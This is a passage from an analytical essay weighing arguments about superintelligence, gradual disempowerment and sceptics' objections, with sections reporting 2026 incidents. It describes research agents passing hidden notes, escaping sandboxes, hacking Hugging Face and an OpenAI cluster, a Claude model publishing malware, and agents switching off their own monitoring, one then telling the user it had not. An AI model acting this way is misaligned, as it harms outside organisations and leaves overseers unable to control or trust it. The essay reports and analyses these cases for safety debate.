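Kulveit and colleagues assume the least capable AI. In their argument, it only has to be good and cheap enough for employers and governments to prefer it to people. Karnofsky's argument requires AI that can do more or less anything a person can do remotely, and Amodei's requires AI that is better than the best scientists in most fields.

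Amodei's "country of geniuses" might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because millions of Nobel-level minds working at several times human speed could do far more than any existing organisation. Amodei therefore imagines machines fairly similar to those Yudkowsky and Soares describe. He disagrees with them more about how likely the machines are to rebel and what governments should do about that risk.

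In Karnofsky's argument, numbers take the place of brilliance. If training a model takes C operations and each copy performs F operations per second, the computers that trained it can then run:

copies for one year = C / (F × 3.15 × 10^7)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a year. If F is 10^16, Cotra's central estimate, and C is 10^32, near the low end of her range, the result is about 320 million copies. If developers found a way to train the same model with a thousandth of the computation, the training computers would run only about 320,000 copies, equal to the workforce of one very large company. The copies could still earn money and multiply, but people would have more time to notice. So the argument depends on how much more computation training takes than running the model, as well as on what the model can do.

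Another problem is that human-level AI may not stay at human level for long. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with the complaint that Amodei considers AI up to the "country of geniuses" and then writes as if progress would mostly stop. Amodei expects AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its present rate, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hundreds of millions of capable AI researchers would presumably help AI reach that level. If superintelligence follows human-level AI within a year or two, the weaker systems matter mostly because they come first, but if it takes decades, people may have to live that long with the dangers that Karnofsky and Kulveit describe.

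### How people would lose control

Karnofsky's scenario still requires AIs to turn against people and cooperate with each other. Zuckerberg hopes that widespread access to AI will create a balance of power, but Karnofsky thinks this wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of people. That is true only if the AIs would rather join each other than compete or serve their owners. Karnofsky also doubts that people could simply turn off the servers, because AIs might pretend to work for a company while using its computers for something else.

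Amodei includes dangers from obedient AI. A dictator who wants to watch everybody and a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen both need a system that does what they say. Better alignment to the user's wishes could make both more dangerous, unless developers also train the system to refuse.

Solving alignment would remove most of the danger that Yudkowsky, Soares and Karnofsky describe, but only part of the danger that worries Amodei. It would help even less against gradual disempowerment, because an AI that does what a company wants also helps the company do without workers.

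### What warning to expect

Yudkowsky and Soares think that good behaviour from a system too weak to win proves little. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but isn't sure they would help. He compares an AI takeover to a civil war, in which people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. In his scenario, AI systems cause trouble in scattered incidents, and the world keeps using AI anyway.

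Gradual disempowerment would give the longest warning, because economists could watch wages and employment fall for years. But the warning would be hard to interpret. Each company that replaced a department with AI would have a good business reason, and a fall in employment might equally mean that people had become rich enough to stop working. The biological attack Amodei warns about would give the least warning, because the group preparing it would try to hide it, and the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

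### Which remedies follow

A halt to superintelligence would not directly address any of these weaker systems. A company could run 300 million human-level AIs without violating the halt. Plan A would encourage something similar inside its guarded data centres, and the guards would be an important precaution if Karnofsky is right. People would rely on those guards for years, against AIs that might include the world's best hackers.

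In his essay, Karnofsky asks readers to take the danger seriously and leaves solutions for later. His argument would support limits on how many copies of an AI a company can run, on their access to weapons and money, and on how much the economy comes to depend on them. Amodei favours export controls on chips and legal limits on AI surveillance, and wants governments to start with limited rules and strengthen them if the evidence supports it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to protect it where it is weakening. Their programme is in some ways the most demanding, because it covers ordinary business and politics and has no obvious end.

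### What a focus on superintelligence gains and loses

Yudkowsky and Soares make a short argument in which somebody builds a machine that can defeat everyone, nobody knows how to make it want the right things, and it wins. A reader can follow this in a minute and see which premise to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain how automation affects wages, how wages affect taxes, how taxes affect politics, and why voters wouldn't stop the process. A government could also forbid building such a machine, at least in theory, but it couldn't forbid "the gradual loss of human influence" in the same way.

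But anyone who doubts that AI will greatly exceed human ability can dismiss the short argument. People who judge AI by its effects describe several routes to catastrophe, so a critic who refutes one still has to deal with the others. An argument that relies on a single route also leaves out the combined risk. If there were three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The real routes aren't independent, because a society careful enough to avoid one would probably do better at avoiding the rest, so the total would be somewhat lower.

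Focusing on superintelligence also draws attention away from less capable systems. Developers could have fully complied with the October 2025 statement and still trained every model involved in the break-ins of 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and had cut many of them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents began leaving each other notes on an internal service for installing software. By the end of the month an agent had used the same service to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not understand why the notes mattered. They had the service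 rebuilt, which happened to erase the notes, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. While looking for answers, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. Most of the agents already had the right answers by then, but thought the grading program would also check how they had found them. It didn't, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

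Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access. On the same day as the alert, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed cheating that training had rewarded, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency for agents to adopt each other's goals. It had also failed to use safeguards it already had. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests. In later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions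 and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. Each model had been asked to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access.

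In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it went on to reason that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

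In July Anthropic thought that these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had found a fourth case and identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning in favour of continuing, and a reckless willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task. It still called the cases "valuable warning shots", and said that nobody had solved the problem of robustly aligning extremely powerful models.

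### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from ordinary coding work that OpenAI reported in October. On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts too. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor to match another program it was copying, then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

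Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation and was developing tests for whether agents tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

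Nearly everything the public knows about such cases comes from the companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's log that runs to spring 2026, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer with no known incidents may therefore have safer models or just publish less.

### How the incidents bear on the arguments

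None of these models greatly exceeded the best humans at nearly everything, and Anthropic's models broke in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. This supports the view that AI well short of superintelligence can escape its operators' control and harm outsiders.

The evidence on coordination, which Karnofsky's argument depends on, is more mixed. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, and some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack a real company, but it resumed after another posted "GO" on the board. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests, and some refused to take part because they thought the hacking was unethical. All of them also came from one company, whereas Karnofsky was most worried about AIs all over the world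 working together.

The agents' motives also differed from the ones Karnofsky imagined. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face breach, described the agents as seeking a score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave until they can win, whereas these agents misbehaved as soon as it seemed useful, in systems whose logs their makers could later read. That is somewhat reassuring, although a more patient system would not have shown up in the logs in the same way.

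Karnofsky's guess about how the world would react has held up quite well. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Most of the work then resumed, though OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August. Axios reports that Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and that he said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. The danger he described came from 2026 models, so his argument for slowing down didn't depend on superintelligence.

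The break-ins don't really test the idea of gradual disempowerment, which would show up in employment and politics rather than in a security log. But one of Anthropic's decisions gave up a little control for a model that was nicer to work with, a small example of the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned.

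### Whether lesser failures can be survived and corrected

Someone who thinks superintelligence is the real danger can accept all this and reply that people survived it. Hugging Face is still in business, investigators worked out what the agents had done, and the developers changed how they train and test. This fits Mowshowitz's relaxed view of weaker AI. Karnofsky partly agrees. He thinks civilisation is robust, and wrote that if unemployment and misinformation were the worst AI could cause, he would probably work on helping people in low-income countries.

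There is evidence that developers can correct their models. In tests based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also traces part of the problem to something the company can fix, which is training exercises that models can pass by cheating. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of such exercises, and in simulations it became willing to attack outside companies. None of the publicly available models they compared it with behaved as badly. Better exercises should therefore prevent some of the harm.

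OpenAI had a similar success with a model built for very long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access when the model failed in new ways during internal use, built tests from the failures, retrained the model and restored limited access. Better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Mowshowitz praised the pause but called the model's willingness to get round its instructions "the most classic alignment failure of all". OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

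So corrections work, but they have not kept up well. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. In August the company introduced automatic alerts that call in researchers and security staff when a model does something dangerous, but in October an agent switched off alerts to the security team. Some tools for finding failures can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

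The reply is strongest for accidents like those of 2026, which did limited harm and left evidence. It is weaker for a biological attack, since a pathogen released with the help of an ordinary AI could kill millions of people before anyone could correct the model that helped to make it. Such an attack would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to leave none. The reply is also weaker for gradual disempowerment, because correction takes political and economic power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have less of both by the time they agree that something has gone wrong.

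## The sceptics' case against the word

The arguments so far treat superintelligence as something people might one day build, but some critics object to the word itself. They say that it describes nothing coherent, that it makes the AI industry's plans look inevitable, or that companies use it to raise money and hire researchers. These objections don't depend on each other, and the critics sometimes contradict one another.

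### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the best-known conceptual objection, that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades, and to remain a tool that people control.

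Kapoor and Narayanan don't think intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could rank far above people, as the word "superintelligent" seems to imply. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and use capability and power instead. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change its surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to the power of the people who use it.

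The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many areas, but by that definition, he argues, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had power because millions of people obeyed him, and a brilliant AI wouldn't automatically have that obedience. But AI may not need brilliance to gain some power. The agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 mostly used basic techniques, which supports the distinction but makes it less comforting.

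*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far worse than people at others. If AI develops this way, it won't rise through human level to something higher, because there is no single level to pass. The paper also warns against dismissing a system because it makes obvious errors, since it may still have great abilities elsewhere.

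The standard definition of superintelligence survives most of this criticism because it compares AI with people field by field. An AI that beat the best humans by a wide margin in every field would outrank them however anyone weighted the fields. The weights matter much more for AGI, where a system may be ahead in some fields and behind in others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the two terms differently for roughly this reason. It calls AGI vague, and notes that AI models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". It reserves "superintelligence" for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks".

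The blogger Noah Smith uses the word more loosely in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that uneven ability can still be superhuman, because people's advantages over animals are uneven too. That is a fair point, but AI that is far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others doesn't meet the standard definition.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Another objection is that superintelligence may be impossible even if the idea is coherent. In a follow-up essay of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that human limits are severe enough in only a few real-world tasks for AI to "blow past human performance", as it did in chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think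 good forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance and the available data, so extra computing power won't help much.

Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect that evolution made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained teams with data and simple software, not unaided brains, and that such teams can improve as their tools do.

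Mathematics has since become the best evidence that AI can surpass the best people at difficult intellectual work. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that AI models were at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto (2026), in *The month AI conquered math*, judged that estimate obsolete by May, and describes what followed:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane.
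- In July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model available to the public, proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture about networks. The person using it had asked it to spend at least eight hours on the problem, but it took one.
- Later that month Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic operations can be reversed.
- On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. An internal version of its Astra model had found them, using computation that would cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices.

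After the Jacobian result, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that some mathematicians found the pace unsettling. Human specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems for decades, so AI had done more than match the experts. The mathematician Terence Tao also thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found its counterexample by brute-force search. The results weaken the general expectation that AI would rarely outperform people by a wide margin, though they don't bear on the predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

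Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though. Proofs are easy to check, so developers can reward a model for correct ones during training. Alberto thinks the same kind of model still writes terrible essays, which nobody can check in this way. Ability has risen unevenly even within mathematics. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

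Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that AI should be compared with a mathematician who uses AI. Tao worked through Fable's counterexample with GPT-5.6, and his explanation made it much easier for others to understand. But this comparison makes it almost impossible for AI to do better than the human, who always has the AI too. A better test is how much the person adds. Tao added a lot of explanation, but Fable had found the counterexample by itself.

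### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that, however clever AI becomes, it helps or harms society only when people deploy it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Companies have to build products around a model, employees have to change how they work, and regulators have to approve some uses. An AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design.

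Yudkowsky and Soares expect raw speed to be a large advantage. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of their book's online supplement, points out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person. But suppose a share t of a project consists of thinking, and AI does that part g times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

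1 / (1 − t + t/g)

If developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of laboratory work and trials, t is 0.4. With g at 10,000, the thinking takes about three and a half hours, but the laboratory work and trials still take six years. In pure mathematics t is close to 1, so nearly all the extra speed counts. This may partly explain why AI could change mathematics within months while most other work changed much more slowly. The formula leaves out the possibility that a cleverer AI might design better drugs that need fewer trials.

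Results on ordinary work are harder to judge than proofs. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

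Many people accept the economic half of this argument and reject the half about safety. One is the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed that employment and growth still looked normal in May, but he thought AI was abnormally dangerous because even its developers couldn't predict what it would be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. They propose building defences throughout society rather than trying to keep the technology from spreading, which they think would be costly and would soon fail because other countries can match frontier models within months.

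*AI is not normal technology* attacks the reasoning more directly, arguing that although AI may affect the world gradually at first, as earlier technologies did, this doesn't mean it will keep behaving like them. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* argues that the name hides how much the theory allows. It describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined company heads leaving most big decisions to AI. If that counts as normal technology, the disagreement with people who expect superintelligence is smaller than it looks.

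In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions for weeks, which seems to count against the guide's claim that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But OpenAI was not running the monitoring that would have given early warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Known precautions might well have worked, so the harder problem may be getting companies to use them consistently.

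### Inevitability and present harm

The political objection is to the effects of talking about superintelligence, whether or not it is possible. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, raised it in 2025. It wrote mostly about AGI, but much of its argument applies equally to superintelligence. It says such talk adds a "veneer of inevitability" to the industry's plans, because if one company doesn't build the technology, another supposedly will. Governments then have an excuse to do little about the AI already affecting people.

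AI Now also thinks that the promise of a vague but all-powerful future machine can be used to justify almost any harm today. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about the harm data centres do to the climate by saying that people won't solve climate change by themselves and AI might. And it thinks talk of such a machine gives AI developers authority over fields they know little about. Nurses and parents have fought for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI, and their experience counts for less if everyone expects a machine to overhaul the whole system soon.

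AI Now also blames people who warn of extinction. It says their warnings make AI look more powerful than it is, which encourages more people to use it and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. MIRI's history gives this some support, since Yudkowsky's early warnings helped to inspire OpenAI.

Proposals for controlling superintelligence also tend to neglect present AI. OpenAI's 2023 plan included no licences or audits for less powerful systems, and the October 2025 statement included no restrictions on existing products. Neither document offers much help to someone whose employer already uses AI to monitor her.

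But the statement also shows that people can use the word against the industry's plans. Its signatories don't accept that superintelligence is inevitable, and many of them had never joined a campaign about AI. AI Now describes plausible ways that talk about the future could crowd out present problems, but doesn't measure how much attention those problems would otherwise have received. The break-ins of 2026 make present and future problems harder to separate, because they harmed companies and gave people who fear superintelligence new evidence about how AI behaves.

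AI Now supported its doubts about AGI with a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, before the mathematical results, so a government that ignored superintelligence because of it would be relying on an old forecast.

### Newport's case that the pursuit does the damage

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that superintelligence is unreal but that pursuing it is dangerous. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* after several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within years. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that companies use the idea of self-improving AI to avoid explaining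 how they would build one.

Newport still wants governments to intervene. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted progress on a hacking test, so it gave agents dangerous features and weak restrictions. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping one gets far enough without crashing to win a contest.

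This position is useful to a government that doubts superintelligence, because it justifies strict testing rules without relying on a forecast. It also explains part of what happened, but reckless experiments can't be the whole cause, because OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring again in October during ordinary coding work.

Newport's technical claim has also become less convincing in one respect. He says that many of the most impressive AI systems have little to do with language models, citing game-playing programs, protein research and self-driving cars. But the mathematical results came from general-purpose language models. Anyone who says that "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing should now be able to name some of them, although the results don't prove that such models will lead to superintelligence.

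### The word as marketing

The commercial objection is that companies talk about superintelligence because it sells. AI Now writes that the promise of AGI has a "market-boosting function", since it keeps money flowing into chips and data centres. It points out that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

Some investors say much the same, but approvingly. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era* describes how the industry moved from AGI to superintelligence "practically overnight" and argues that the story helps to shape the technology. Foundation Capital also claims that AI has passed human level, and as a venture-capital firm it is not a neutral judge of that, but the piece is good evidence that investors care about the story. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Safe Superintelligence, which had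 no product, was worth $30 billion, although investors were probably paying for Sutskever's record as well as the story.

Meta is a better test of whether the word attracts staff, because its advertising business could pay for the work without new investors. When it set up its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it also invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Altman said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

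The name was apparently not enough to win researchers over, since Meta also offered them fortunes. It may have helped with those who were already rich and wanted the most ambitious project, but there is no identical lab with a plainer name to compare Meta's results with. The spending suggests that Zuckerberg expected something valuable in return, though not necessarily a superintelligence in the usual sense. His later use of the word for an assistant that plans baking recipes is good evidence for the sceptics.

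People with nothing to sell also use the word. Good and Bostrom wrote about the idea decades before anyone could use it to raise money. The October 2025 statement had more than 133,000 signatories, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), though other counts are lower. That paper asks whether a far more capable machine could ever hold legitimate authority over people, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers how such machines would affect the legal system.

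A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Newport, who is as hostile to the AI companies as any of the sceptics here, also doubts that money is the main explanation. He mentions OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks sincere belief drives their irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, exposing the word as marketing wouldn't change much, because its most important users believe what they are saying.

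### Which sceptics have changed their minds

The leading sceptics have changed their positions little. Newport published his essay after the summer's mathematical results and still called superintelligence a fairy tale. Kapoor and Narayanan were still defending their thesis in May 2026, before most of those results and before the break-ins became public. Expectations in mathematics, where Litt's estimate lasted four months, have changed more than views on whether superintelligence makes sense.

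Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views, just as a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more confident in them, because their argument is about how slowly society changes. That is consistent, but critics could complain, as they do about Yudkowsky and Soares, that hardly anything observable in the near future could prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. They do name AI that can improve itself as one development that would make it more likely that they are mistaken. Around the start of 2026, *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* in Scientific American still treated this as a distant prospect, because people had to set the goals, design the experiments and decide what counted as progress.

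## Why impact-defined milestones lost ground

Kapoor and Narayanan judge AI by what changes when people put it to use. The researchers who adopted the term "transformative AI" after 2016 did much the same, and OpenAI partly did so by tying AGI to economically valuable work. Since 2023, people seem to have moved away from such milestones and towards superintelligence, which is defined by ability.

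### Whether they did

There seems to be no published count of how often people have used "transformative AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" over time in papers, forums, company calls or legislatures. Two counts cover earnings calls, but neither separates AGI from superintelligence. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* cites the data company FactSet, which since 2015 has counted the earnings calls on which large American companies mention AI. The average was 94 calls a quarter over ten years and 149 over the last five. Axios' *OpenAI is the hot buzzword on corporate earnings calls* (2025) counted "OpenAI" 19 times on a single Microsoft call.

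The closest evidence for Congress comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. About 20 members took it very seriously, and the search found nothing substantial from 151. The paper scored members' views rather than their word choice, and did so only once, so its results can't show a change in vocabulary.

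The only evidence for the shift is individual examples, though some are good. Cotra, whose 2020 report was the best-known forecast of transformative AI, put superintelligence in the subtitle of a November 2026 post. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders described AI to the Senate by its effects, as the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record (2026)). By September, he was calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defined as a mind smarter than any human. In a hearing quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Counterexamples include Anthropic's mission statement and Coefficient Giving's fund, which both still use "transformative AI".

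A raw count of uses of "superintelligence" would rise even if nobody had changed their mind about milestones, because Meta and Sutskever have both put the word in the name of an organisation and the US administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

The retreat from "AGI" is easier to document because so many executives announced it. Goldman (2025) collected examples that August in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Altman, who in January had been confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, now called it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, who in April had predicted AGI within three to five years, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought AGI was overhyped. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* added Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who considered the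 term outdated, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who compared it to hypnosis.

These are two separate changes, and an explanation of one may not fit the other. Researchers and funders had used "transformative AI", which the public hardly knew, while companies had used "AGI", which most people understand as a level of ability.

### Whether effects come too late to be a warning

A milestone defined as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be hard to miss, but it would give little useful warning because it is reached only when the change happens. Karnofsky's automated-science test is an extreme case. It depends on which technology people later credit with the transition, so a government that waited for that judgment would act decades too late.

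Anthropic has run into a smaller version of this problem. On 26 October 2026, it warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the filing and takes its title from the company's description of its evidence.

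But Anthropic's example doesn't really favour measuring ability over measuring effect. A benchmark score measures ability, and it also comes late, because the research that produced a better model is over by the time anyone tests it. The delay is probably months, whereas economic statistics might take years, so measuring ability has an advantage, but a smaller one than the argument suggests.

There is also some evidence that economic effects would build up gradually. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked whether AI automates work in sudden jumps confined to a few tasks or improves steadily across many. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, and found little sign of sudden jumps. If AI spreads through the economy in the same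 way, economists should see wages and employment move well before the change is complete. But the workers were judging what AI can do, and employers may adopt it slowly for years and then all at once.

The larger difficulty is that effects show up late in the data. This was already true in 2016, when Karnofsky chose to define transformative AI by its effects, and Cotra had dealt with the problem in 2020 by forecasting an ability instead. But after 2023, people expected the transition sooner. A two-year delay in the data matters far more to Altman, who in 2024 thought superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, than to someone who expects transformative AI in 2050.

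### Ability and measured effect

By some measures, AI's ability rose very fast in these years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the hardest programming tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do tasks that take 12 hours, about 1,400 times as long.

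The Remote Labor Index gives a very different picture of the same model. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025 to test whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. It has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Together they took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People compare each AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

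At launch, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects (six). Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% (ten). In mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% (about 38), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the current rate may well be higher.

Part of the gap comes from differences between kinds of work. In programming, AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate didn't fall at all as the time a human needed rose. Models still couldn't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Extrapolating from programming to the rest of the economy would have given badly wrong predictions.

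The tests also show how easily people could overestimate AI's usefulness. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator because its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human ones, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.25%. Checking a project properly takes skill with professional software, and an AI judge has the same weaknesses with that software as the AI workers it grades.

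The index is still a test of ability, because it measures what AI could do for clients, not what clients have bought. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it alongside two similar tests. They expect better scores to accompany more real use, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An AI that completed every task might still be unable to do a whole job, which involves vague requests and changes of plan.

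Data on actual effects are more modest, except for the AI companies' own sales.

| Measure | What it tracks | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's programming tasks | Ability | From 30 seconds (GPT-3.5) to 12 hours (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Ability at paid work | From 2.5% (October 2025) to 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| American productivity | Effect | No clear change from AI by July 2026 |
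| Job cuts that companies attribute to AI | Effect | More than 100,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| Leading AI companies' revenue | Effect | Grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026 |

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed 490,000 earnings-call transcripts. It found executives talking much more about AI and productivity, but about 95% of the sentences that mentioned both referred to future gains. The effects were not yet clearly visible in national productivity data. State of AI cites a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, in which nearly 90% reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their companies over three years.

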